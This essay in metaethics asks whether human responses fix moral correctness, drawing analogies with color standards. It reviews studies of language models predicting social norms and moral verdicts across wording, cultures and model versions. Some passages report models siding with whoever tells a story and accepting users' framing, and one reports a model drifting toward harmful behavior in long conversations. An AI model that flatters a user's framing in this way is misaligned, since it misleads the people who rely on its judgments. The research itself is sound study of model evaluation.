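Constructivists define moral correctness without a panel of judges. The philosopher Sharon Street starts from a person's own evaluative standpoint, which is everything the person values and takes to be a reason for acting. On her view, a judgment about what Dana has reason to do is correct if it withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of Dana's other judgments about reasons, given the ordinary facts. Suppose Dana believes that friends must never let each other be ruined, and the printing bill would ruin Omar. If nothing else she values outweighs this, she had reason not to lie, even if she never connects that belief to her lie.

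Dana's values can imply a judgment that she would never give, so even a perfect prediction of her answers could miss it. A model meant to find that judgment would need her values as an input, and the correct output might be different for someone who cared about other things.

Street accepts this consequence even in the extreme case of a perfectly consistent Caligula who valued torturing people for fun above everything else. He would have reason to do it, though she doubts that real human beings are much like him. Kantian constructivists, such as Christine Korsgaard, argue instead that anyone who values anything is committed to valuing humanity, so every consistent standpoint leads to some of the same moral conclusions. Ben-Moshe mentions an objection from moral realists, who say that a view is really realism if nobody constructed the values at its core. Street could reply that her starting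 values are only attitudes that people happen to have, and that their existence is a matter of psychology.

### When ideal judges disagree

The average of 4.5 after full reflection could hide a split. If half of the people settle on 2 and the other half on 7, a model that predicts 4.5 is off by 2.5 for everyone. By contrast, the average choice of pure green, 504 nm, was a good guess at a stranger's choice because most people's choices were close to it.

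A split would do more damage to Firth's theory, because his definition refers to *any* ideal observer, meaning every one. If one ideal observer would condemn Dana's lie and another would approve of it, neither response is shared by all ideal observers, so the lie is neither wrong nor right. If ideal observers often split in this way, very few acts are right or wrong.

Firth's traits remove many causes of disagreement, including ignorance, self-interest and anger. But two observers who are "otherwise normal" could still differ in temperament or upbringing, which are roughly the differences Hume thought no standard could settle. One could add traits until all the observers agreed, for instance by specifying how much sympathy they feel. The choice of traits would then determine the verdict, and critics doubt that anyone can make that choice without moral assumptions.

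Ideal observers may not need to agree on everything for their responses to fix moral correctness. Ben-Moshe cites an intermediate position from Thomas Carson, on which, if ideal observers agree about some moral issues but not others, correctness would be the same for everybody on the issues where they agree and relative on the rest. Ideal observers might all condemn slavery, for example, but disagree about white lies.

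Andy Egan's *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* describes the same difficulty for theories like Lewis's. If being a value means producing a certain response in all of us, and people's dispositions differ enough, then nothing is a value. If it means producing the response in some of us, value splits into value-for-me and value-for-you. Lena could then say "it was wrong" and her brother could say "it wasn't" without contradicting her, just as one person can say "I'm hungry" and another "I'm not" without contradiction.

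Egan's reply is a form of relativism in which a value judgment is partly about the person making it. Judging that honesty is a value means taking oneself to be disposed to respond to it in the relevant way. Lena accepts the same thought that her brother rejects, so they disagree, but the thought can be true for her and false for him. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that Firth's theory can already account for real disagreement. Since Firth's definition doesn't mention the speaker, Lena and her brother are making opposite claims about the same observers. That explains their disagreement, but it doesn't show that the observers would agree with one another.

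Michael Smith's theory depends more heavily on convergence than Lewis's, because he holds that a reason for one person to act in certain circumstances is a reason for anyone in those circumstances. People start with different basic desires, so reason would have to be able to correct those desires so that they converge. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) now thinks his original account of how reason can criticize such desires is wrong, though he thinks an analysis of what it is to be an agent provides a better account.

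If the relativists are right, there is no single correct rating of Dana's lie for a model to match. Its developer could still have it report the split, or give separate predictions for people with different values. The 1931 table has the same limitation on a smaller scale, since it gives everyone the same answer, even an older man with a yellow lens who needs a different one.

### If no human response fixes the answer

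Moral realists, as the term is used here, hold that moral facts do not depend on what anyone thinks or feels about them, even under ideal conditions. Hume rejected this view but described it accurately when he wrote that duties "must antecedently exist, in order to their being perceiv'd". He thought it followed that animals would have the same duties as people but lack the intelligence to notice them. A realist can reply that only a creature that can understand reasons can have duties, even though its understanding does not create them.

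Realists can also answer Hume's challenge to find the vice in a murder. Wrongness need not be one more item beside the motive and the blow. It may be something that the facts of the case add up to, as the positions of the pieces on a board can add up to checkmate. (John McDowell and David Wiggins, whose views *Seeing Color, Seeing Emotion, Seeing Moral Value* describes, hold that values involve human responses and are still there to be discovered, and they give authority to the responses that a thing merits.)

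For a realist, people's responses to Dana's lie are only evidence about whether it was wrong, and even a unanimous response could be mistaken. A model could therefore judge better than every human being without paradox, just as a carpenter's square can check a right angle better than the eye. Learning from human writing would not rule this out. A detective can work out from twenty unreliable witnesses something none of them saw, and a model might similarly apply a principle people accept to a case where habit or self-interest has kept them from applying it.

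The realist would struggle to tell such a discovery from a malfunction. Carpenters can check a square against other measurements, but people who disagree about morality also disagree about what would count as a comparable check.

Even if realism is false, a model could be right where everyone alive is wrong. If the standard is how people would respond in good conditions or after full reflection, a model could predict that response correctly and still disagree with what everyone says now. Realism matters if people have reflected as fully as possible and all agree that Dana's lie was harmless, but the model still rates it at 8. The model may then be right if realism is true, but if Michael Smith's earlier theory is true, it is mistaken in the same way as a colorimeter that classes a ripe tomato as green.

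## Language models compared with individual people on social and moral judgments

An ordinary survey can measure only one of the four possible standards for judging Dana's lie, the current average. Most tests of language models use this standard. One of the most detailed comparisons with individual people concerns manners rather than lies.

### Predicting 555 everyday norms

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used a survey of 555 people in the United States. The survey combined 37 behaviors, such as belching, flirting and working on a laptop, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview, which also makes 555 scenarios. Each participant rated how appropriate the behavior was in some of these scenarios, using whole numbers from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).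 Each scenario received about 40 ratings, and their average counted as the correct answer.

The researchers asked each language model to estimate, to two decimal places, the average rating that US respondents would give. They asked five times per scenario and averaged the replies. They scored people and models by mean absolute error, which is the average distance between a person's or model's ratings and the group's average ratings. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was off by 0.68 points on average, less than any of the 555 participants.

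Decimals give a model an advantage, because a person who has to choose between 6 and 7 cannot match an average of 6.43. The researchers therefore also rounded the models' estimates to whole numbers.

| Model | Mean error with decimals | Mean error with whole numbers | People it beat with decimals | People it beat with whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.85 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
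| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The study's abstract compares GPT-4.5's result with decimals to the other models' results with whole numbers, which makes GPT-4.5's lead look larger than it was. With whole numbers, two of the 555 people did better than GPT-4.5.

GPT-5 is newer than GPT-4.5 but had a larger mean error, even though its estimates rose and fell with the human averages slightly more closely, accounting for 91% of their variation against 89% for GPT-4.5. Strimling and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 was less well calibrated. Adjusting its scale might remove some of the error, as it would for an instrument that always reads too light.

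That GPT-4.5 beat every participant is also less surprising given how much individual ratings varied. The human averages had a typical standard error of 0.32, which, with about 40 ratings per scenario, implies a standard deviation of about 2 for individual ratings (0.32 × √40). If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, one person's rating is typically 1.6 points from the average, and the mean of six people's ratings is about 0.7 points from it. GPT-4.5 was therefore about as accurate as the mean of six people's ratings, which is enough to beat almost anyone who answers alone.

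One explanation is that a model learns from text written by a very large number of people, so its estimate is already a kind of average. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* quotes a description of such models as a "distilled form of crowdsourcing".

### A prediction and an opinion

The models predicted the average rating, while the people gave their own. Suppose Priya loves dogs and rates bringing one into a bar a 9, though she knows that most people would say 5. The study counts her answer as an error of about 4 points. If the researchers had asked her to predict the average, she would have said 5 and been almost exactly right.

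Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are mainly reporting what they perceive as the shared norm, and only partly a personal preference. On that view, Priya was trying to estimate the same thing as the models. This is plausible for belching at a job interview, where few people have a private opinion that differs from the public one, but less plausible for dogs in bars. The researchers acknowledge that the tasks differ and suggest asking people to predict the averages, as the models did. Their results show that the models' predictions were closer to the consensus than people's own opinions were, but the same people might have done much better if asked to predict the consensus.

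The choice of standard matters more for moral questions. A vegetarian who thinks eating meat is wrong knows that most people disagree, and she isn't trying to report their opinion. If the standard is the current average, her view counts as a bias, like a colorist's excessive severity. But her view may be closer than the average to what people would think after full reflection, which is another possible standard.

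Few of the 37 behaviors raise moral questions. Fighting and spitting come closest, and most of the others are matters of etiquette, such as chewing gum or sitting on the floor. The participants also came from one country, so the results don't show whether the models could predict norms elsewhere.

### Errors that the models share

GPT-4.5's largest mistakes help show when a second model would be useful. The table gives the four models' errors on four of GPT-4.5's ten worst scenarios. A minus sign means the model's estimate was too low.

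| Scenario | Human average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 | −0.69 |
| Reading in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 | −1.92 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 | +2.38 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 | −2.63 |

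Only GPT-4.5 was badly wrong about waving to a friend, so averaging the four models' judgments removes most of that error. Averaging hardly helps with kissing and mumbling because all four were wrong in the same direction.

Reading in church is an intermediate case. Three models rated it much too low, while GPT-5 rated it too high. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the three models' estimates fit someone reading privately during a service, while the participants probably thought of reading hymns, prayers and scripture. If so, the participants and these models were judging different acts, much as the smell panel judged an impurity while the smell model predicted the odor of the pure molecule. This is a guess, since nobody asked the participants what they had pictured.

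Across all 555 scenarios, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29, for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, to 0.60, for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chance error in the survey's human averages contributes to this correlation because it affects every model's measured error in the same way, but by a rough calculation it accounts for only about 0.1.

If *n* models have equally large errors, and every pair of them has a correlation of *r*, the typical error of their average is

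√[(1 + (n − 1) r) / n]

times the error of one model. The mean of the six correlations in the study is 0.49. With four models, the formula gives 0.79, so averaging removes about a fifth of the error. If the errors were independent, it would remove half. Even an unlimited number of such models could not get below 0.70, the square root of 0.49. The models are in the position of the colorists under the yellowish lamp, perhaps because they learned from much the same text. Strimling and colleagues suggest, for example, that films and novels make kissing at the movies look more acceptable than it is to the people in the next row.

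Adding people to a group may help more than adding models if people and models make different mistakes. In medicine, *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* reports that groups combining physicians and language models diagnosed cases more accurately than physicians or models alone.

### Precision when the wording changes

A technician can test a color instrument's precision by measuring the same tile twice, and the nearest equivalent for a language model is to ask it the same question again. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) did this with 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models had to say whether the fault lay with the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times for 96.1% of the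 disputes, and DeepSeek V3 did so for 86.6%. The range was similar in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), where Claude models repeated their earlier answers 97.5% to 98.8% of the time after two to four weeks, and a GPT model did so 85.6% of the time after a few days.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva also used another model to rewrite the disputes without changing the conflict. Trivial edits, such as a different location or time of day, changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as simple repetition did. Retelling the story from another point of view, without the forum's usual language, changed 24.3%. Changes to the instructions mattered about as much. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions to a different part of the prompt changed 22.5%.

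In one dispute, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, since caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models returned a verdict that nobody was at fault. The researchers then replaced his closing question, about whether he was in the wrong, with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." After that change, three of the four returned a verdict against him. A human reader might also think worse of a man who ended his story that way, so the change in verdict is not clearly a malfunction. A change in verdict is harder to defend when only the instructions to the model change.

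Verdicts changed mostly in unclear cases. Across all the rewrites, verdicts that blamed no one changed 54.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed only the other party. Teeth whose color lies between two shade tabs cause the same difficulty. Models that write out their reasoning before answering were not clearly steadier. Four of them changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the instructions changed.

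Averaging the answers to several wordings would reduce the random part of this variation, but some of it is systematic. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the models a dispute with no instructions, the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. The models mostly responded with sympathy and practical advice. Testers of a moral instrument could choose the wording that produces answers closest to people's and keep it fixed, much as a color laboratory fixes the angles of the light and the sensor.

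Older models were even less consistent. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated an experiment in which models decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Relabeling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed the models' preferences.

Developers can train a model to be more consistent without making it more accurate, which in measurement terms improves its precision but not its trueness. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), swapping the order of the options changed a model's verdict in 14.3% of ambiguous dilemmas before training and 6.6% after. But the trained model accepted the user's framing of a problem slightly more often (7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%). It also sided with whoever told the story almost as often as before, even when each side of the same dispute told it in turn.

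People's moral judgments also shift with wording and the order of the cases. Whether the effect is larger in models is unsettled, according to *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026). Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not measure how often people's verdicts changed on the same rewritten disputes, so their results cannot show that a model is less consistent than the average reader of the forum.

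Language models often disagree. Pairs of models gave the same verdict on 63% to 77% of the original disputes. When two models disagree, at most one of them can match the human response, as with the two dental devices, but models that agree may still share an error.

### Biases in moral choices

Some of the errors language models make in moral judgment are exaggerated versions of human ones. According to *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), earlier research, including work by Cheung and colleagues from 2025, found that models match human preferences in clear cases but show uncertainty or exaggerated biases in complex ones. A bias that is weak in people could therefore be stronger in a model that learned from them. A colorimeter's filters and tables, by contrast, may fit the standard observer badly but do not tend to magnify an observer's mistakes.

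A model can also fail by giving the same answer when the moral facts change. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) first confirmed that four models' ratings of 30 published moral scenarios resembled people's. The researchers then altered the scenarios' meaning by changing a few words. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, but the models rated the two campaigns about equally. The models were already old or small for 2025, and newer ones may well rate the campaigns differently. The test is still a good one, because a model that has learned the usual answers to familiar cases can score well on them and still misjudge altered versions.

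### Trueness across societies

Norms differ between countries much more than color matches do, so a model that predicts American opinion well may predict opinion poorly elsewhere. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested this with a survey of over 25,000 people in 90 societies, who rated 150 scenarios from −2.5 to 2.5. Four models estimated the average rating of each scenario in each society.

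Within a typical society, the estimates correlated strongly with the survey results (0.83 to 0.87). Much of this agreement comes from norms that societies share, so a model can do well without knowing what is particular to any one of them. When the researchers instead compared societies on one scenario at a time, the average correlation was only 0.23 to 0.33. Sampling error in the survey cannot explain such low correlations, since a perfect model would have reached about 0.90.

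The models also made societies look too similar. The spread of their estimates across societies was 43% to 49% of the spread in the survey. Similarly, the estimates from the models of smell mixtures were too close to the middle of the scale. The language models did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper, possibly because people write more about how countries differ over kissing. Asking in the local language helped only a little. None of the four models reproduced the differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, in English or in Arabic.

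Eriksson and colleagues also compared each model with individual respondents.

| Model | People it beat, average society | Lowest society | Highest society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 17% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 4% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 55% | 5% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 2% | 92% |

GPT-5 did better than 99% of participants in the American study, but in the cross-society study it was only slightly better than the typical respondent in the average society. In at least one society, it did better than only 5% of respondents. The two studies used different scales and scenarios, so their figures are not strictly comparable, but GPT-5's performance varied widely between societies.

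Some of this error looks correctable. All four models rated behaviors as less acceptable than people did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points on average, and exaggerated the differences between scenarios within a society. Anyone with a modest local survey could adjust for both. The weak correlations between societies are a more serious problem, because rescaling a model's ratings can't correct its errors about which society is stricter about, for example, arguing at a party.

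The human averages came from unrepresentative samples, and about 70% of the participants were students. However, asking GPT-5 specifically about university students made little difference, and the averages for students alone were almost identical to those for the full samples.

When the question named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. A user in Nairobi who asks whether something is acceptable, without saying where, may therefore get an answer close to the model's idea of American opinion. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* which found that models also tend to overestimate the moral concerns of people in Western nations and underestimate those of people elsewhere.

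Language can also change how severely a model judges. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) found that models ranked moral priorities similarly across languages, with an average correlation of 0.88, but judged more leniently in Chinese. This is more like a shift in an instrument's scale than a different set of values. Bilingual people also tend to be more lenient when they reason in a foreign language.

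One standard observer can be used everywhere because people with normal color vision make similar matches wherever they live. A model that predicts moral responses would need something closer to a separate set of predictions for each society, and the survey of 90 societies suggests that the four models' predictions differed too little between societies.

### Changes between versions

The CIE's 1931 table is still in use, but OpenAI retired GPT-4.5 within months of the tests in which it beat all 555 participants. Nobody outside the company can now repeat the measurement with the same model, and its successor had a larger error. In the study of 90 societies, GPT-5.4 also had a larger error than GPT-5, but the comparison is not quite fair because GPT-5 reasoned before every answer and GPT-5.4, with its default settings, did not.

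Versions of a model can also differ greatly in other kinds of judgment. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had successive models review the same scientific papers. With one version of the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 95% of them and Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 21%. Changing the instructions moved either model's acceptance rate by at most 25 points, much less than this 74-point gap. These were judgments of scientific merit, but a company that used a model to judge complaints about staff would have the same reason to worry that an upgrade could change the verdicts.

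A model can also change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* also found changes under an unchanged name and recommends repeating some of the old questions before combining data from different dates. This is the same precaution as measuring a white tile before a day's work with a color instrument. For a language model, the equivalent of the tile would be a set of cases for which people's average responses are already known.

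The standard set by human responses needs updating from time to time, because people's norms change. Eriksson and colleagues asked the models to estimate how norms in 26 societies had shifted over about twenty years. Guessing that every behavior had become more acceptable would have given the right direction in 56% of scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 65%, and the other three models in 46% to 52%. New surveys are therefore a safer way to update the standard than asking a model what has changed.

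### Models and people on moral material

Two studies compared models with individual people on material closer to morality. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) used more than 250,000 labels that nearly 700 people had given to over 100,000 texts from social networks, news and forums. The labels recorded which moral values each text expressed. Three models typically ranked among the best 25% of the human annotators, and they missed far fewer instances of moral content than people did.

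In this study the models and the people did the same task, which removes the main weakness of the etiquette comparison. The researchers also allowed for disagreement between annotators instead of treating the majority's answer as correct. But recognizing that a post appeals to loyalty is different from judging whether the loyal act was right.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) asked six models and people who were not philosophers for actual moral judgments on twelve published scenarios. Each had to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and name any further information that would help. Another 590 people then compared pairs of responses without an answer key.

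No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five tasks, and several did better. GPT-4o had the largest advantage, in identifying relevant features, equivalent to judges preferring its answer about 58% of the time. The researchers chose the best of four to six human answers to each scenario, so the models were compared with a better answer than the typical person's. However, a fluent style may have impressed the judges as much as the content did.

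### Predicting a verdict and reasoning about it

Kilov and colleagues object that most other tests measure how well a model predicts people's moral verdicts, which is different from reasoning well about morality. They argue that nobody would call a system good at arithmetic for perfectly predicting people's answers, because it would reproduce their mistakes, including the common belief that division always makes a number smaller.

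One reply is that a colorimeter has no experience of red either, yet people trust it because its readings agree with those of careful observers. The arithmetic example works because a division problem has a correct answer whatever anyone believes. Color is instead defined by human responses, so a device that always predicted the human response that defines a color would always be right. The comparison with arithmetic therefore assumes that moral correctness does not depend on human responses, which is the point in dispute.

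In some areas of law, ordinary people's judgment is close to being the standard. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) uses language models to estimate what ordinary people consider reasonable, repeating three published studies on negligence, consent and contracts. An accurate prediction of how a jury might see a driver's conduct would be useful to a lawyer, however the model produced it.

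The reply works only if the model predicts the right response. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Delphi, an early system for moral judgment, learned from 1.75 million human judgments, mostly by educated people in the United States. That is far more data than Wright and Guild had, but their observers worked under controlled conditions, whereas people paid to label moral cases may be hurried or badly informed. Even if morality is as response-dependent as color, a model that predicts such answers perfectly will reproduce the mistakes those people share, as Kilov and colleagues fear.

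Reasoning may also matter for new cases. A color instrument can deal with a paint that no observer has seen because experimenters tested the assumption that color matches add up. No equally well-tested rule describes how moral considerations combine, so knowing how people judge a lie and how they judge a broken promise is not enough to calculate how they will judge an act that is both. People would have more reason to trust a model with unfamiliar cases if it could reason soundly from one case to another.

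The explanation a model gives for a moral judgment is only weak evidence of the reasoning behind it. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five recent models' quick answers with their answers after extended reasoning. The verdict changed in 1% to 9% of scenarios, depending on the model, and for every model the ethical theory it cited changed more often than the verdict. For GPT-5.5, the verdict changed in 6% of scenarios and the theory in 11%. If the cited theory can change while the verdict stays the same, the theory may not be what produced the verdict.

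### Who prepares the case

Kilov and colleagues make a second objection, which is harder to answer with the colorimeter comparison. Most test scenarios are a few sentences long, and their writers have already decided what is morally relevant. In the story of Dana and Omar, a reader learns about the savings because the writer chose to mention them. In life, Dana's friends would also know what Omar was wearing, what he had for lunch and how his last job ended, and they would have to notice for themselves that the savings mattered.

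To test this, the researchers wrote twelve new scenarios with irrelevant details and without morally loaded words. The models lost their advantage, and three of the six were significantly worse than ordinary people at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with judges preferring its answer to the human one about 41% of the time. The models were no worse than people at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. Professional philosophers, added for this round, did no better than the other people on any task.

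The differences were modest and the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current models may have caught up. The study was designed to look beyond the prediction of human verdicts, but it still had to rely on them to determine which answer was better. Nearly 600 members of the public chose the better answer in each pair, and on average about 73% of those who judged the same pair agreed.

The answers people can choose from can influence a verdict as much as the details they are given. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) added a compromise and another alternative to dilemmas with two options. People and most of the models chose the compromise more often than any other option. If a study with only two options found that 60% of people would choose A over B, it might therefore describe a choice that few of them would make if they could suggest something else.

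Color laboratories also prepare their samples by cleaning the panel, choosing a flat part of it and keeping out stray light, and the instrument's accuracy depends on that work. But a sample of red paint contains everything the instrument needs, whereas a description of Dana's lie contains only what its author thought worth including. If the author omits the savings, a model that perfectly predicts how careful readers would respond to the description will still rate the lie as harmless. Unlike a colorimeter, a model can ask a question to help correct this. In the second experiment by Kilov and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Flash was worse than ordinary people at identifying what mattered in a story but better at identifying what else it would help to know. In this case, that would include how Omar planned to pay the printer.

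## Whether good moral judges can be described without moral assumptions

When Kilov and colleagues compared models' moral reasoning with people's, nearly 600 members of the public decided which answers were better. Someone who suspects that some of them were poor judges needs a way to identify the good ones. For color, this takes an eyesight test and the right lighting. Crispin Wright devised a general test to separate the properties that people's best judgments determine from those they merely detect. He concluded that color qualifies as a property that judgments determine but moral qualities do not, because nobody can say who the good moral judges are without making moral judgments.

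### The chameleon problem

In Wright's version of the biconditional, the response is a judgment, such as the judgment that a tomato is red. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thinks that simpler responses, such as nausea or amusement, cannot capture how people's responses are related to a quality in areas like morality. A first attempt at the equation for red would be:

*x is red if and only if, were conditions optimal, S would judge that x is red.*

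A red chameleon that turns green when the light goes on is a counterexample, since S would judge it green in good light. Writing the equation for green instead doesn't help, because the chameleon would then count as green while it is still red in the dark.

Johnston dealt with such cases by appealing to a thing's own intrinsic features. Wright moves the conditions to the front instead:

*If conditions are optimal, then x is red if and only if S judges that x is red.*

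He calls this a *provisional equation*. In the dark, the equation's opening condition is false, so it implies nothing about the chameleon's color. With the light on, the chameleon is green and S judges that it is green, which is consistent with the equation. But the equation also implies nothing about the color of a tomato in a closed refrigerator. It would still fail for a creature that changed color because somebody had judged its color, but ordinary objects don't do that.

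People change their behavior when somebody is watching. A man might keep a cruel joke to himself because a careful listener has sat down at the table, so an equation about what she would have heard could fail in the same way as the first equation for red. But moral judges can often assess a remark the next day, whereas the chameleon's red has gone.

### The four conditions

A provisional equation for squareness is presumably also true, but Wright doesn't think judgments determine shape. So he sets four conditions an equation must meet.

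- *A priori*: anyone who has the concept can know by reflection that the equation is true, without observation or experiment.
- *Substantial*: the description of optimal conditions cannot include a phrase such as "and nothing prevents S from telling what color x is", which would make S's judgment correct automatically.
- *Independent*: the description cannot assume any facts about which things have the property. For example, it cannot require the object's color to stay the same while S looks, because the object would then need to have a color before anyone had judged it.
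- *Extremal*: nothing explains why the equation meets the other three conditions better than the hypothesis that people's best judgments determine the property.

Wright added the fourth condition because of cases like pain. Provided that a woman has the concept of pain, she is in pain if and only if she judges that she is. This equation meets the first three conditions, but it does so because people are directly aware of their own pains, not because judging that they are in pain makes it true.

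### Why color passes

Someone who didn't know an object's color could still check all of Wright's conditions for judging it. A meter can measure the light, and an examiner can test a person's eyes by having them match lights, which doesn't require naming any color. The CIE's conditions for its color-difference formula mention a gray background, and gray is a color, but a laboratory can restate this as a surface that reflects about a fifth of the light at every wavelength.

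The word "red" still appears on both sides of the equation, and S must have the concept of red. Wright considers this harmless because he isn't trying to define redness in other terms. And S can have the concept without knowing what color any particular tomato is.

It is less certain whether the equation is a priori. It seems to follow from what "red" means, but Yates doubts that people can know any equation of this circular kind by reflection alone. The equation would be a priori if it gave the content of the concept, but a judgment that already contains a concept cannot define it. For color, the response can instead be a sensation, the one people have when they look at ripe tomatoes, so that the equation doesn't repeat the word "red".

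Whether color meets the fourth condition is also open to dispute. On Pettit's theory, the way people learn the word "red" is enough to explain why the equation is a priori, whether or not redness itself depends on responses. But color clearly meets the second and third conditions, the two that cause trouble for morality.

### Jones's remark

Wright's moral example, from a 1988 address, is the judgment that a remark of Jones's was "culpably insensitive". He doesn't say what the remark was. Suppose that Jones joked at lunch about women who can't keep a husband, in front of a colleague whose divorce he knew about. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, conditions are optimal for judging the remark if the judge, S,

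- examines Jones's motives, the remark's consequences and the consequences he could have foreseen;
- makes no mistake of logic or about non-moral facts;
- takes account of every morally relevant consideration;
- gives all this her full attention;
- is "morally suitable", which means that she accepts the right moral principles or has the right moral intuitions or sentiments; and
- has no doubt that she meets these conditions.

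Checking whether S is morally suitable takes moral judgment, while checking whether she knows about the divorce does not. One obvious test of suitability is whether she makes culpably insensitive remarks herself, but applying it requires knowing which remarks are culpably insensitive, and S's judgment was supposed to determine that. The equation therefore fails the independence condition.

The description also fails to be substantial, because it comes close to meaning "whoever gets it right". A judge who has the right principles, knows all the facts, overlooks nothing and reasons perfectly could hardly be wrong about Jones.

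Deleting moral suitability from the list would not be enough to fix this, because the third item, that S took account of every morally relevant consideration, has the same defect. Perhaps the colleague laughed along, or Jones was going through a divorce of his own. To check whether S met this condition, someone must first decide whether these facts are morally relevant, and that is partly a moral decision.

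Wright avoids a similar obstacle in his account of intention. People usually know what they intend, but only if they aren't deceiving themselves, which they can do in endlessly many ways. Instead of making the absence of self-deception a condition, he presumes it unless there is evidence against it. That evidence can come from what a person does, as when a man says every year that he intends to leave his job and every year renews his contract. If we presumed in the same way that S is morally suitable, the evidence against it would mostly be her bad moral judgments, and we would need moral judgment to recognize those.

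Wright concludes that whether someone is qualified to make moral judgments is partly and "irreducibly, a moral question". He doesn't think moral qualities are like shape either. An object's shape is related to its size, position and motion, and there is a causal explanation of how people come to see shapes accurately. He knows of no comparable explanation for moral qualities. He thinks comparing moral qualities with colors only encourages misplaced confidence that morality is objective.

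### Choosing a panel

Suppose a developer asks 100 people to rate Jones's remark on the same 0-to-10 scale used for Dana's lie, and plans to use their ratings as the standard for a model. Eighty people give ratings that average 7 and the other twenty give ratings that average 2, so the overall average is 6. The twenty read the story carefully, understood that Jones knew about the divorce, and would give the same ratings a month later. They think hurt feelings are the hurt person's own problem.

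All twenty would pass a neutral check for self-consistency, like the one the odor panelists had to pass. If the developer drops them for being callous, the standard rises to 7.0, and the developer has assumed that callousness is a defect in a judge. If the average is meant to show how wrong the remark was, the developer also makes a moral assumption by keeping them, namely that their views deserve the same weight as anyone else's.

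The developer can predict how these 100 people would rate the remark without taking such a position. In that case all of them belong in the average, just as all voters belong in a poll. A problem arises when the developer or a user treats the prediction as an answer to whether Jones did wrong.

The same issue arises earlier, when a company collects human judgments to train a model. A company that discards annotators who often disagree with the majority treats the majority's morality as correct, and one that tells annotators to pay attention to hurt feelings takes a side about Jones. These positions may well be right, and few people would object to leaving out raters who enjoy seeing others humiliated. But the model's agreement with the panel cannot show that the company chose the panel well.

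### Judges with only non-moral traits

*Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* observes that response-dependence theorists rarely count everybody's actual responses and instead privilege some. The obvious reply to Wright is to pick out the privileged responses by non-moral traits of the judge, such as being informed and impartial. Firth defines his ideal observer this way.

Suppose a judge called Victor is as well informed, impartial, calm and consistent as Firth requires, and can imagine the colleague's humiliation in detail. He doesn't mind it, and he wouldn't mind his own. The requirement of impartiality doesn't exclude him, because he disregards everyone's feelings equally. The requirement of a vivid imagination doesn't exclude him either, since a skilled bully often understands exactly how his victim feels.

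Firth also requires his observer to be otherwise normal. If this means statistically ordinary, it excludes Victor, because most people mind humiliation. But the same rule would exclude an unusually compassionate person, and if most people were like Victor, it would include him and exclude the sympathetic minority. It seems harmless to exclude unusual eyes when defining "red", because there is no further standard by which they might be better. But early opponents of slavery were often unusual in their own societies, and few people now think this made them worse judges.

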